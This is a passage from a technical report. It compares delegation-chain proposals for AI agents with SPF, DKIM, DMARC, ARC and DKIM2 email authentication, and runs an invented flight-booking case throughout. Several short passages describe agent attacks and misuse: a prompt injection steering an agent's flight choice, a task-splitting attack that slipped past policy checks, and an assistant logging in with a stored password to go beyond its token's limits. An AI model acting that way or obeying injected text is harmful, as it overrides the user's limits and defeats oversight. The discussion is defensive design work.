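| `signature` | The issuer's signature and details of the key | Signature of the assistant's provider |

The issuer signs the token while the chain is still empty. Each new hop then gets a signature that covers the issuer's signature, all earlier hops with their signatures, and the new entry:

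```
hop_signatureₙ = Sign(k, [root_signature, hop₁, …, hopₙ₋₁, new_hop])
```

Anyone who alters the first hop therefore invalidates its signature and every later one. To verify a token, a program goes through seven steps and rejects the token at the first failure:

1. Check that it recognizes the protocol version.
2. Check that the token hasn't expired.
3. Verify the issuer's signature.
4. Check that the hop numbers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, without gaps or repeats.
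5. Rebuild the signed data for each hop and verify its signature.
6. Check that the chain is no longer than the maximum, if there is one.
7. Check that the session identifier matches the current session.

The program needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the time, so it can work offline. In step 3, Helixar instructs the verifier to remove the signature field and check the rest of the token. But the issuer signed the token when its chain was empty, so a program that followed this instruction literally would reject any token with a hop in it. The program has to empty the chain before checking the signature.

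The hop signatures are also weaker evidence than they appear. Dalugoda (2026), who designed the protocol, explains in *HDP* that version 0.1 signs every hop with the issuer's key. A signature therefore shows that the issuer recorded the hop, not that the named agent produced it. If the assistant's provider is the issuer, it could write the travel agency's entry itself. The agency must either ask the provider to sign its entry or hold a copy of the provider's key, which would let the agency forge the whole token. Dalugoda plans to give agents separate keys in version 0.2.

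The paper also reports that verifying a ten-hop chain takes less than 2 milliseconds and that such a token is about 4 to 8 kilobytes. It doesn't describe any test that produced these figures, and it gives no hardware or number of runs. The time is plausible, because Dalugoda puts one signature check at under 0.1 milliseconds and a ten-hop token needs eleven checks.

HDP doesn't implement the narrowing rule. The issuer fixes the scope at the start, and a hop has no field for tighter limits. The scope has no price field, so Ana's €1,140 ticket could pass all seven steps. An investigator might notice that an agent had entered "buy business-class ticket" as its intended action after a request for a cheap flight, but only if the agent described its plan honestly. Helixar states that HDP creates an evidence trail and is "not a capability boundary". The company leaves enforcement to other software.

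### Who must be online, and who sees the chain

Other designs start from OAuth, which many companies already use. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) covers requests that pass through many programs inside one trust domain, a group of systems with common security rules, such as the airline's network. When Ana's request arrives, the airline's gateway exchanges the incoming token for a transaction token, which identifies Ana, the program that requested the token and the purpose, and usually includes details such as the price. Every program must pass the transaction token on unmodified, so none can widen the limits.

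A transaction token may stay valid longer than the token it came from, which violates the narrowing rule's limit on time. The excess is normally small because transaction tokens last minutes or less. But the token service can issue replacements that expire even later, and Tulshibagwale and colleagues only recommend limiting the number of replacements. A replacement may reduce the permitted actions but never expand them.

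The basic transaction token has no field for the agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes putting the agent in the `act` field and keeping the principal in `sub`.

Transaction tokens must not leave their trust domain. *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Fletcher, Kasselman and O'Dell, 2026) adds an intermediate step for a call from the agency to the airline. The agency's authorization server issues a short-lived grant, which the agency's agent exchanges for an access token at the airline's authorization server. The grant can't exceed the transaction token's scope, and it must leave out the agency's internal call chain. The two companies also need an agreement in advance. The agency's server doesn't have to include a price limit held outside the scope, so the airline may not receive it.

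Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) try to make the nested `act` entries dependable in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. Their draft offers six profiles, one for each combination of two kinds of evidence and three levels of disclosure. In a "declared" profile, the airline trusts the authorization server's account of the chain. In a "verified" profile, each actor also signs its own step. Depending on the profile, the airline sees the full chain, a selected part of it, or only the current actor.

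Full disclosure would let the airline base a decision on the earlier actors, which plain token exchange forbids. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) is meant to make `act` consistent across token types. A companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance*, provides signed receipts that show which issuer added each actor.

Reece wants the airline to be able to verify authority from a company with which it has no specific agreement, without contacting that company during the sale. None of these drafts provides this much, and Reece proposes no mechanism for it. Something must still establish that a key belongs to "Lisbon Travel Ltd", and according to the draft, no mechanism can remove the need for this initial trust.

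| | Transaction tokens | Actor chains | Cross-organization requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be online | The token service when it issues or replaces a token; between companies, both authorization servers | The authorization server at every exchange | Not the originating company, if the airline has stored its keys and recent cancellations |
| Who learns the whole chain | Nobody from the token alone; investigators join logs by transaction number | Every recipient under full disclosure; otherwise recipients see a selection or one actor | No single company observes it all; the companies combine their records later |
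| What happens at a hop that doesn't take part | The next program receives no valid token and can refuse the call | An exchange outside the profile yields an ordinary token, without the draft's guarantees | The draft specifies no mechanism |

The third row matters most for Ana. If the agency calls the airline under its own account, the airline's systems can start a new, valid chain that names the agency as the principal instead of Ana. If the agency's agent forwards an HDP token without adding an entry, the airline's agent can add the next number in sequence, leaving no visible gap in the chain. A macaroon handles this case better because Ana's limits stay attached when an agent forwards it. Many agents may not take part at all. Dalugoda cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that only one of 30 deployed agent systems, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

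When tokens are checked offline, an agent can keep acting after someone withdraws its authority, until its token expires. If Ana cancels while a token has 60 seconds left, an agent that makes ten calls a second could make 600 more. Tallam reports work by Parakhin showing that unauthorized operations grow with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime, while a limit on the number of operations caps them at any speed. Reece would have the airline store a list of cancellations and refuse requests when the list is too old. The airline would then have to choose how much delay to tolerate.

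### What a valid chain proves

If every signature is valid and every hop follows the narrowing rule, the airline can conclude that authority passed from Ana's account to the agency's agent and that the sale is within her limits. This assumes that each party kept its keys safe and that nobody stole a token or joined parts of different chains.

A valid chain doesn't show that the purchase served Ana's request. A prompt injection could make the agency's agent pick a flight with an overnight layover in an airport, and the chain would still be valid if the ticket was within her limits. Reece places this problem outside the draft's scope because limits on authority can't stop an agent from misusing authority it legitimately holds. Dalugoda also accepts that HDP can't detect when an injected instruction leads a genuine agent to record a genuine hop with a misleading description.

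Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. Tallam describes one agent that reads dataset X, a second that reads dataset Y, and a third that combines the results. Each may have permission for its own step, yet the combination could reveal something the user has no right to know. Tallam also cites an attack in which researchers split requests into innocent-looking subtasks that jointly broke security policy. Checking one hop at a time would have given little reason to block them. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

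A valid chain may also have nothing to do with how the action happened. If Ana's assistant has her airline password as well as a valid token for a €280 ticket, it can log in as her and buy the business-class seat without using the token. Reece therefore assumes that the authority in the chain is the agent's only means of access. For that to be true, the assistant's provider would have to keep Ana's password from the assistant, and the airline would have to detect and refuse agents that log in as customers.

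## Checking who sent an email: SPF, DKIM and DMARC

A delegation chain helps Ana only if her assistant, the agency and the airline all take part, and the designs for agents are too new for anyone to know whether companies will. Email has a much longer history. It began with no way to verify a sender, and engineers later added three checks. Researchers have measured how many organizations use these checks and how often they set them up badly.

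### Why anyone could forge a sender

Mail servers pass messages along using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from 1982. Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2023) point out in *Lazy Gatekeepers* that SMTP was designed without any way to verify who a sender is. The sending program supplies two sender addresses, and under SMTP alone it can put anything in either. Servers use the first, the "envelope sender", for tasks such as returning mail they can't deliver. The recipient sees the second, the "From" address, in their inbox. The two can differ for good reasons. For example, a marketing company that sends an airline's newsletter may put the airline's address in "From" and its own as the envelope sender, so that it receives the undeliverable copies.

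Forging an email's sender address stayed easy for decades. In *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, Hu, Peng and Wang (2017) sent a message to their own Yahoo account with a US immigration service address in the From field, and it reached the inbox.

### One forged message, three checks

Suppose a fraudster learns that Ana wants her money back and sends her this email, in which all the names are invented:

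```
Sending server:   203.0.113.7
Envelope sender:  bounce@cheap-mail.example
DKIM signature:   d=cheap-mail.example
From:             Airline Refunds <refunds@airline.example>
Subject:          Your refund of €1,140
```

The fraudster owns the domain cheap-mail.example and has no connection with the airline. Ana's email provider can run three checks on the message. All of them use the Domain Name System (DNS), a public directory where a domain's owner can publish information about it.

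The Sender Policy Framework (SPF), introduced in 2003, checks the sending server:

1. The fraudster's server connects and gives an envelope sender at cheap-mail.example.
2. Ana's provider looks up that domain's SPF record and finds `v=spf1 ip4:203.0.113.7 -all`, which permits that one server and no others.
3. The server's address matches, so SPF passes.

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), a standard since 2011, checks a digital signature:

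1. The fraudster's server signs the body of the message and some of its header fields, including From. It attaches the signature and the name of the signing domain, cheap-mail.example.
2. Ana's provider fetches that domain's public key from DNS.
3. The signature is valid, so DKIM passes.

Both checks worked correctly, but they tested cheap-mail.example, a domain that Ana may never see. The fraudster can legitimately authorize a server for that domain and sign mail with its key. The DKIM signature also shows that nobody has altered the false From address since the fraudster signed it.

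Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC), first published in 2015, adds the missing comparison:

1. Ana's provider takes the domain from the From address, airline.example.
2. It looks up the airline's DMARC record and finds `v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@airline.example`.
3. It compares airline.example with every domain that passed SPF or DKIM.
4. The only such domain is cheap-mail.example, which doesn't match, so DMARC fails.

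DMARC's term for this match is alignment, and one aligned pass is enough:

```
DMARC pass = (SPF pass  AND SPF domain aligned with From domain)
          OR (DKIM pass AND DKIM domain aligned with From domain)
```

Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical. Relaxed alignment, the default, only requires them to belong to the same organization, so news.airline.example matches airline.example. Herr and Levine (2026) write in the current specification, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, that relaxed alignment is enough for nearly all domain owners.

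The `p` in the airline's record is its policy for mail that fails. The airline can set it to `none` to express no preference, `quarantine` to mark the mail as suspicious, which usually sends it to the spam folder, or `reject` to ask the receiver to refuse it. The `rua` field gives an address where receivers can send regular summaries of the mail they saw from the domain.

Ana's provider still makes the final decision. Herr and Levine forbid providers from rejecting a message solely because of a `reject` policy, since some genuine mail also fails the check, for example after passing through a mailing list. A provider with no other evidence should treat the message as suspicious, which would put the fraudster's email in Ana's spam folder. Herr and Levine doubt that their advice will change what providers do.

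### What a pass vouches for

If an email from refunds@airline.example passes DMARC, Ana's provider can tell that the airline authorized the use of its domain, but not who wrote the message. None of the three checks verifies the part of the address before the @ sign, so an email sent by a thief with a stolen employee password would also pass.

A pass isn't evidence that the sender is honest either. The fraudster could register airline-refunds.example, set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC properly, and pass all three. The fraudster could also keep the display name "Airline Refunds" but send from an address at cheap-mail.example. Herr and Levine say both tricks are outside DMARC's scope.

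The domain owner's authorization may also be far too broad. Czybik and colleagues examined 12.8 million domains in 2023 and found that 34.7% of those with SPF records allowed more than 100,000 internet addresses to send their mail. Most of their owners had copied a line, recommended by their email or web hosting company, that authorized all of that company's servers.

To test the danger, Czybik and colleagues rented web space from five hosting companies for about €30. At four of them, they could send mail that passed SPF for other people's domains, 26,095 in total, including those of banks and political parties. Since DMARC accepts an aligned SPF pass, a forger who put one of these domains in both sender fields would pass DMARC too. The domains' owners had authorized the servers, much as Ana might authorize "any discounted fare" without considering what it covers.

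Outright mistakes, such as writing `ipv4` where the standard requires `ip4`, were less common, appearing in about 2.9% of SPF records. The team emailed 111,951 domain operators about their errors, and two weeks later 3.3% of the errors were gone.

### How many domains use DMARC

The most detailed recent measurement comes from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). In *From Matrix to Metrics*, presented in February 2026, Länge, Ballreich and colleagues checked 100,000 popular domains from Tranco, a research ranking of websites, every day from April to December 2025. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* covers Tranco's top million in July 2026. The table compares these results with earlier figures. Its last column counts domains whose owners ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails the checks, and two of the figures in that column are calculated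 from the published counts.

| Domains measured | Date | With a DMARC record | Quarantine or reject, as a share of all domains measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Various samples | Before 2019 | Under 5% | – | Studies cited by Länge and colleagues |
| 12.8 million | 2023 | 13.6% | – | Czybik and colleagues |
| Top million | May 2023 | 22.6% | – | Czybik and colleagues |
| Top million | 2025 | About 50% | Under 20% | Kondo and colleagues, cited by Länge and colleagues |
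| Top 100,000 | April 2025 | 55.6% | 25.8% | Länge and colleagues |
| Top 100,000 | December 2025 | 58.4% | – | Länge and colleagues |
| Top million | July 2026 | 45.8% | 21.5% | Berezin |

The figures differ partly because popular domains are more likely to use DMARC. Czybik and colleagues found it on 22.6% of the top million domains but on 13.6% of their whole sample, so a study that includes less popular domains will report lower adoption.

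The choice of denominator matters even more for enforcement. Berezin's headline figure is that 46.9% of domains with a DMARC record enforce it, or 21.5% of all one million domains. The Internet Society reports that 64.0% of domains with a record enforce it in its own sample. It also found that, after adjusting for popularity, DMARC adoption varied by mail provider, from 80.6% among Google Workspace customers to 89.4% among Microsoft 365 customers.

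Researchers also define good protection differently. In the KIT sample, 16.1% of domains had a `reject` policy. The share was 14.4% when Länge and colleagues also required an address for reports, and 13.1% when they required the policy to cover all mail and all subdomains. They recommend this last configuration, which 14.8% of domains had by December.

Small differences between studies are therefore weak evidence of a trend. The fall from about 50% in 2025 to 45.8% in 2026 may only reflect differences in how the two teams counted, but the rise from under 5% to around half is far too large to explain this way.

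### What moved adoption

In 2017, Hu and colleagues asked the email administrators of 4,000 popular domains why so few domains used the checks. Nine answered, which is too few to tell how common each of their views was among administrators.

One reason was that the benefit went to other people. An airline that publishes SPF and DMARC records mainly protects the customers of other email services from forged mail. One administrator said he was motivated to check other people's records but not to publish his own. Of the eight participants' systems that the team could measure, seven ran all three checks on incoming mail, but only three published both SPF and DMARC records.

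Some administrators were waiting for more organizations to join. Others had little control over their DNS entries. Some didn't know every service that sent mail for them, because departments had bought marketing tools without telling central IT. Several feared that a mistake would block their genuine mail.

Google and Yahoo changed these incentives. In October 2023 they announced requirements for anyone sending 5,000 or more emails a day to their users, which took effect during 2024. According to MediaPost, the main requirements are both SPF and DKIM, a DMARC record with a policy of at least `none`, and an aligned From address. Microsoft introduced similar requirements in May 2025. A company that ignored them risked having its mail blocked or sent to spam, so failing to adopt DMARC now hurt the sender.

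Berezin found a jump in adoption that coincided with the 2024 rules. This is good evidence that the rules worked, because the same measurement covers the periods before and after. Microsoft's rule had no visible effect in the KIT data, where adoption rose at a constant rate throughout 2025. Many large senders may have already complied to meet Google's and Yahoo's requirements.

The rules increased enforcement much less, because a policy of `none` satisfied them. The most common DMARC record in Berezin's data is `v=DMARC1; p=none;`, which appears on 58,064 domains. It contains no instruction for receivers to act on forged mail, and it lists no address for reports, so the domain's owner doesn't learn about forgeries. According to DMARCguard, in November 2025 Gmail began rejecting more mail from senders that break Google's rules, but the rules themselves didn't change.

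Herr and Levine recommend starting with `none` and collecting reports, so that the owner can find forgotten servers and outside companies that send its mail before asking receivers to block anything. This can take many months, and nothing then forces the owner to move to a stricter policy. In April 2025, 35.7% of valid records in the KIT sample collected reports but offered no protection, and another 15.5% did neither.

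The KIT team scanned domains daily for eight months and found that 89% didn't change their settings. Of the 4,069 domains that added a record, 63% first chose a setting that offered no protection. Of the 2,160 that ended up with the recommended configuration, about three quarters came from a weaker policy with reports, and 19% came directly from having no record.

In 344 cases, a domain went from no record to `quarantine` or `reject` with reports, and then back to no record. Länge and colleagues suspect that in many of these cases too much genuine mail had failed, as the administrators feared in 2017, but they cannot confirm this from their data.

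About 1% of DMARC records (625) were invalid. Of these, 202 had a faulty address for reports, usually because the owner had left out "mailto:". Another 162 broke the basic format, often with commas or spaces where the standard requires semicolons, and 122 pointed to a domain that couldn't receive reports. A few owners had misspelled the policy, for instance as "quarantinei". A free checking tool would have caught most of these errors, so part of the problem is that owners didn't check their records.

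In May 2026 the IETF published a new version of DMARC, RFC 9989, as a proposed standard. The 2015 version was informational, meaning it was not an IETF standard. RFC 9989 removes a setting that let domain owners apply their policy to only a percentage of messages, which Länge and colleagues think many owners misunderstood. It also changes how receivers work out which domains belong to the same organization. These changes may reduce errors, but they give the owners of those 58,064 domains no new reason to revisit their records.

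### Web Bot Auth, a similar check for agents

Websites have the same problem identifying automated visitors that mail servers had identifying senders. A program gives its name in the User-Agent field, but that name, like any other agent name, is easy to copy. A website can also check the visitor's internet address, but companies rent addresses from cloud providers, so the address may not show who is using it.

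Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with a signature. Meunier (2025) announced the first drafts in May of that year, and an IETF working group has since taken up the project. The version of September 2026 is by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, who work at Cloudflare and Google. If Ana's assistant used it to visit the airline's website, the steps would be:

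1. The assistant's provider publishes its public keys at a web address on its domain, assistant.example.
2. The assistant signs its request. The signature covers at least the airline's domain name or the full address of the page, and the request includes the web address of the keys.
3. The airline's website fetches the keys and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can recognize requests from that address and decide how to treat them.

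According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that web address signed the request. It doesn't show whether the agent is harmless, whether anyone authorized the request or who operates the agent, though people often describe the check as verifying the operator. If the keys are in the standard location on assistant.example, the airline can connect the request to whoever controls that domain, which is about as much as DKIM establishes for an email.

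The airline would learn nothing about Ana from Web Bot Auth, because the draft doesn't cover user authentication, authorization or delegation. Meunier and Major also advise against keys for individual people, because websites could use them for tracking. Web Bot Auth could show that software made the booking rather than Ana's own browser, but the airline would still need a mandate or a delegation token to know what she allowed.

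If a signature covers only the airline's domain name, anyone who captures it can attach it to a different request to the same website until it expires. To serve as evidence of a particular purchase, the signature would also have to cover the details of that purchase.

The draft also has no counterpart to DMARC's `reject` policy, so the assistant's provider can't announce that it signs all its requests and that websites should refuse unsigned requests that use its name. An impostor can copy the assistant's name and leave out the signature. Meunier and Major state that a missing signature is not evidence of anything, since most web requests have none.

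### What carries over to agents

Large email receivers can make senders adopt authentication checks such as DMARC. Google and Microsoft receive the mail for 38.6% of the domains with mail servers in Berezin's data, so few bulk senders could ignore their requirements. Card networks and large retailers could similarly refuse agents that don't provide a record of who authorized them.

They would find it harder than the email providers did. An email provider loses little by blocking a newsletter, but an airline that turns away agents may lose the sale to a competitor. A blocked agent may also be able to log in as Ana through an ordinary browser, while a bulk sender that fails Google's checks has no similar way around them. And an organization could meet most of the email rules by changing its own domain's settings, while a delegation chain needs every company along the way to add to the record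 on every request.

Email also shows that publishing a record doesn't mean anyone enforces it. A company could give all its agents signed mandates and still sell Ana a €1,140 ticket if nobody compared the ticket with the mandate. Counting the companies that issue mandates would be as misleading as counting DMARC records. It would be more useful to know how many purchases a service checks against the buyer's limits, and what it does when a purchase fails the check.

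Spending limits on agents are easier to enforce than DMARC policies. Mail providers hesitate to reject messages that fail DMARC because legitimate messages can fail it too, but a €1,140 ticket exceeds a €300 limit whatever route the request took. A service could therefore enforce such limits from the start, and it has reason to, because months of monitoring alone would let through irreversible purchases. Even without enforcement, a stored authorization chain would help someone investigating a disputed purchase. By contrast, a domain owner whose DMARC record has a policy of `none` and no address for reports gets no such evidence.

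DMARC's alignment check also suggests that a system should display the same identity it verifies. If the airline verifies the agency's signature but then logs "booked by Ana" using a name the agency typed in, that name is as easy to forge as the From address once was. The airline should compare the name it records with the principal in a token it has verified.

The airline, however, has to check that each party authorized the next, which DMARC's test doesn't do. DMARC compares two domains that should belong to the same organization. Ana, her assistant and the agency are supposed to be different parties, so the same test would reject every delegated purchase.

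Email authentication does little to distinguish a domain owner from a company sending mail on its behalf. Herr and Levine note that a domain owner has no generally accepted way to list outside companies that may sign its mail. If an airline hires a marketing company, the marketing company's messages pass DMARC only if they use the airline's own domain for SPF or DKIM. The checks then don't show which of the two sent the messages, which in OAuth's terms is impersonation rather than delegation.

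## Keeping the trail when intermediaries change the message

SPF, DKIM and DMARC work best when a message goes straight from the sender's server to the recipient's. But much email passes through an intermediary, such as an old address that forwards everything or a mailing list that sends each message to its members. Engineers have spent more than ten years trying to keep a reliable trail across these intermediaries. Agents need a similar trail, and they change messages far more than a mailing list does.

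### How forwarding and mailing lists break the checks

Suppose the airline writes to Ana's old university address, which forwards her mail to her current provider. The university's server leaves the airline's domain in the envelope sender, so Ana's provider checks the airline's SPF record. The university's server isn't listed there, so SPF fails. As Adams and Levine (2026) point out in the IETF draft *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, the airline can't list every forwarder because there are too many and they keep changing. But the airline's DKIM signature still matches if the university didn't change anything the signature covers, and that one pass is enough for DMARC.

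A mailing list often breaks DKIM too. Suppose Ana's choir is flying to Lisbon and the airline sends a new departure time to the choir's list. The list adds a tag to the subject line and a footer with an unsubscribe link. The airline signed the text without the footer, so its signature no longer matches. If the list uses its own domain as the envelope sender, SPF passes for the choir's domain but not for the airline's. DMARC therefore fails, even though the message is genuine.

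Some lists solve this by putting their own address in the From field. The message then passes DMARC, but Ana sees the choir's list as the sender, much as the airline sees only the agency when the agency books through its own account. Many domain owners instead choose weaker DMARC policies so that receivers don't reject their forwarded mail. *Forward Pass* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2023) gives this as another reason for the low enforcement figures.

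### What the Forward Pass study found

Liu and colleagues tested forwarding at 16 email providers and four mailing list services. They opened accounts at each, forwarded messages to other accounts of their own, and worked out from the results how each service forwarded mail. The services followed no common standard and used four methods, which differed in which sender addresses they rewrote.

The team then found four ways to combine these differences so that a forged message reached an inbox. The most far-reaching attack relied on six providers, including Microsoft's Outlook and Apple's iCloud. Many organizations list their provider's servers in their SPF records. If the provider forwarded a forged message from those servers, the message could pass as the organization's own. This exposed 32% of US .gov domains and more than 12% of the 100,000 most popular domains. Another attack worked on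 all four mailing list services, though mostly against domains with a DMARC policy of `none`.

By the time the study came out, nine providers had responded:

| Response | Providers |
|---|---|
| Fixed the reported problems | Gmail, Zoho, Hushmail, Freemail |
| Fixed them partly | Microsoft, iCloud |
| Promised to start enforcing DMARC | Gaggle |
| Tried spam filters but remained vulnerable | Mail2World |
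| Did not consider them vulnerabilities | Runbox |

Liu and colleagues observe that a company that forwards messages carelessly endangers other companies' users, and not necessarily its own. The recipients can't fix the forwarder's settings, and the forwarder has little reason to. A travel agency whose agent passes on forged requests would also have little reason to fix the problem, since the airline or the customer would bear the loss.

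### ARC: signing what each intermediary saw

The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was the first serious attempt to repair the trail. Engineers drafted it in 2015, and the IETF published it as an experiment in 2019. With ARC, the choir's list would do three things:

1. It checks the airline's message on arrival and writes down the results, in this case that SPF, DKIM and DMARC all passed.
2. It adds the tag and footer, and signs the changed message.
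3. It seals its entry with another signature, which also covers the entries of any earlier intermediaries.

Ana's provider finds that DMARC fails. But it also finds a record showing that DMARC passed earlier, with a valid seal from the choir's list, and it can use this as a reason to deliver the message.

However, the provider has to trust the mailing list's operator. A dishonest operator could accept a forged message, record its result as "pass" and sign that record. The signature would be valid because the operator did write the record.

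Adams and Levine want the IETF to reclassify ARC as "Historic", its label for specifications that people should no longer use. Their main reason is that a mail provider relying on ARC needs to know which intermediaries are honest and competent, and there may be thousands of them. Nobody managed to build a reputation system for this in ten years. Instead, providers kept lists of a few intermediaries they trusted, which worked between companies that knew each other but not across the whole internet.

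ARC also identifies who changed a message but not what they changed. Ana's provider can't tell whether the list added a footer or replaced the departure time.

An earlier version of the draft, Adams and Levine (2025), *Concluding the ARC Experiment*, includes two points that the April 2026 version leaves out. The first is that attackers had altered messages after a trusted intermediary vouched for them, then passed them to receivers who relied on that intermediary. The second is that only about 10,000 domains had sent mail with ARC signatures, compared with 9.5 million DKIM records. This comparison is a little unfair to ARC because any domain that sends mail can use DKIM, while only intermediaries need ARC, and a few very large ones may handle much of the forwarded mail.

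Seth (2026) made this sort of objection on the working group's mailing list in January. He had seen evidence that the largest mailbox providers, particularly Google and Microsoft, had strongly adopted ARC and found it valuable. He added that, on their mainstream support pages, these providers tell senders who modify messages to use it. He wanted data from them before any decision, and thought a replacement such as DKIM2 should retire ARC. Neither he nor Adams and Levine say how many genuine messages ARC has saved from rejection, which would be the best evidence on whether to keep it.

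The IETF has since begun reclassifying ARC as historic. The working group's new charter, on the IETF's *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc)* page, says ARC has had "neither noteworthy uptake nor sufficient impact". The group's only task is to change ARC's status, and its target for requesting approval is November 2026. According to the document history of the IETF's *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (2026), the group adopted the draft on 22 April. The draft was revised on 21 October and was still work in progress at the start of November.

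### DKIM2: declaring every change

DKIM2, the proposed successor to DKIM, keeps ARC's chain of signatures and adds a record of what each intermediary changed. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), who work at Yahoo, Google and Fastmail, wrote the current draft, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, dated 1 November.

Here is the airline's message to the choir, before and after the list handles it:

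```
Version 1, from the airline
Subject: New departure time
Your flight to Lisbon now leaves at 10:40.

Version 2, from the choir's list
Subject: [Choir] New departure time
Your flight to Lisbon now leaves at 10:40.
To leave this list, visit choir.example.
```

On the first hop, the airline computes digital fingerprints of version 1 and signs them together with the envelope sender and the recipient. On the second hop, the list checks the airline's signature, makes its changes and computes new fingerprints. It also adds a "recipe" for undoing the changes. If it changed nothing else, the recipe would be:

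```json
{
  "h": { "subject": [ { "d": ["New departure time"] } ] },
  "b": [ { "c": [1, 1] } ]
}
```

The `h` part restores the old subject line. The `b` part copies only line 1 of the body, which removes the footer. The list then signs everything so far, including the airline's signature, and adds its own envelope sender and recipient. It must also set a flag to record that it is sending the message to many people.

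| | First hop | Second hop |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | airline.example | choir.example |
| Envelope sender | notices@airline.example | bounces@choir.example |
| Recipient | members@choir.example | ana@mail.example |
| Message | Version 1 | Version 2, with a recipe for version 1 |

Ana's provider works backwards:

1. It checks that the message arrived with the envelope sender and recipient in the second signature.
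2. It verifies the list's signature and compares version 2 with its fingerprints.
3. It follows the recipe to rebuild version 1, compares that with the airline's fingerprints and verifies the airline's signature.
4. It checks that the hops join up: the airline sent the message to choir.example, and the next envelope sender is at choir.example.
5. It checks that the domain in the From field belongs to the airline, which signed the version where that address first appeared.

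DKIM2 puts the recipient's address in each signature, which makes a signed message harder to reuse. Today, a spammer can get a reputable company to sign one bad message and then send copies to thousands of strangers, and the company's DKIM signature stays valid on every copy. Under DKIM2, the spammer would have to sign as an intermediary, which would give receivers evidence of who sent the copies.

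An intermediary that can't or won't describe how it changed the body can attach a "null recipe". Everyone can then see that it changed something, but nobody can rebuild the earlier version, so the message can't pass in full. Clayton and colleagues expect null recipes only where the intermediary has a contract with the next recipient, for example a security company that filters a customer's mail. An intermediary could also remove all the signatures and start a new chain, but it would then need a From address that matches its own signature, so it couldn't keep the airline's address.

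Vittorio (2026), in a reply on the DKIM working group's mailing list, defended a proposal to separate the signed chain from the recipes that record changes, and to make the recipes optional. Levine had objected that ARC had also based decisions on the chain alone, and that this hadn't worked. Vittorio answered that ARC failed because its signatures didn't include the sender and recipient, an omission that DKIM2 corrects. He also argued that recipes could restore content that an intermediary removed on purpose, such as a confidential passage or a malicious attachment.

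Vittorio is right that ARC lacked this protection against reuse. But Ana's provider can't tell from the addresses whether the list changed the departure time, so someone tracing a change would still want the recipe. His privacy objection also applies to agents, since a record of every earlier version of a request would show the last company what the first had left out.

A full pass in DKIM2 shows only that the message arrived by a plausible route and without undeclared changes. Clayton and colleagues state that it doesn't show whether the declared changes are benign. The choir's list could change 10:40 to 14:40 and declare this in its recipe, and the message would still pass. Ana's provider could at least find the altered line, because the list would have changed only a few words.

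### Three rewordings of Ana's request

Agents don't usually add footers. An agent summarizes a conversation, translates it or turns it into a plan, and the next agent receives a new text. In this invented version of the Lisbon booking, Ana asks for one thing more than a low price:

| From | To | Text | What happens if she cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her assistant | "Book me a cheap flight to Lisbon on 12 March. I may have to cancel, so only book it if I can get my money back." | She gets a refund |
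| Assistant | Agency's agent | "Low-cost flight to Lisbon, 12 March. The client's plans may change, so she needs a flexible ticket." | Unclear |
| Agency's agent | Airline's agent | "One seat to Lisbon, 12 March, at the lowest fare with free date changes." | She can fly another day |
| Airline's agent | Booking system | "Business class, 12 March, free date changes, non-refundable, €1,140." | She can fly another day |

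Each agent could defend its own step. People use "flexible" for both refundable tickets and tickets with free date changes. If business class was the only fare left with free date changes, €1,140 was the lowest fare that met the agency's request. But by then the request had lost Ana's condition and most of the meaning of "cheap".

Suppose that every agent signs both the text it received and the text it sent, as a careful delegation chain might require, and that all the signatures verify. They show which agent wrote each text, that the texts are in the right order, and that nobody altered a text after its author signed it, but they don't show whether a reworded text kept its meaning, such as whether "flexible" means the same as "I can get my money back".

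A signed chain of this kind would still help an investigator, who could read all four texts and see in a minute or two how the refund was lost. The assistant's wording was ambiguous, and the agency's agent chose the wrong meaning. But if the chain contains only fingerprints of the texts, the investigator has to get each text from the company that holds it, and can use the fingerprint only to check that the company handed over the right one.

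The airline is in a harder position at the moment of sale. DKIM2's recipes work because the mailing list's changes are small and mechanical. Nobody can reconstruct Ana's sentence from "a flexible ticket", so an agent that passes on only its summary has in effect attached a null recipe. Clayton and colleagues treat this as an exception that needs a contract in email, but it would be the normal case for agents.

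An agent could attach the old text in full, and DKIM2's format would allow this because a recipe can include every line of the earlier body. But the airline would then have two different texts and would have to decide whether they express the same request, which it can't do by comparing fingerprints. Banning changes isn't an option either, because people use agents so that they can write one sentence and let software work out the details.

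### Three remedies

**Carrying the original request.** The assistant's provider could sign Ana's exact words, and every agent would have to pass them on with its own message. The airline's agent would then see "only book it if I can get my money back" next to the agency's request for free date changes, and could stop or ask for clarification. The HDP token is similar in that the issuer signs a plain-language description of the task before the first hop, but the description need not use Ana's own words.

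This works only if the last agent reads the original and gives it priority over the newer, more specific instruction. The original may also be incomplete or out of date. If Ana writes "same as last time, but on the 12th", the airline can't act on that message alone, and if she changes the date an hour later, the message is wrong. To be useful, the original has to come with any later corrections and any earlier messages it depends on.

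Passing along more text also creates privacy and security risks. Ana may have explained that she might cancel because of an operation, which the airline doesn't need to know. If her request includes an email that somebody else wrote, any hidden instruction in that email would reach every agent in the chain.

**Sending structured limits with the text.** The assistant could send signed limits, including `"refundable": true`, with its message. Even if the agents reworded the text, a program would still block the sale of a non-refundable ticket, and the airline would learn nothing about the operation.

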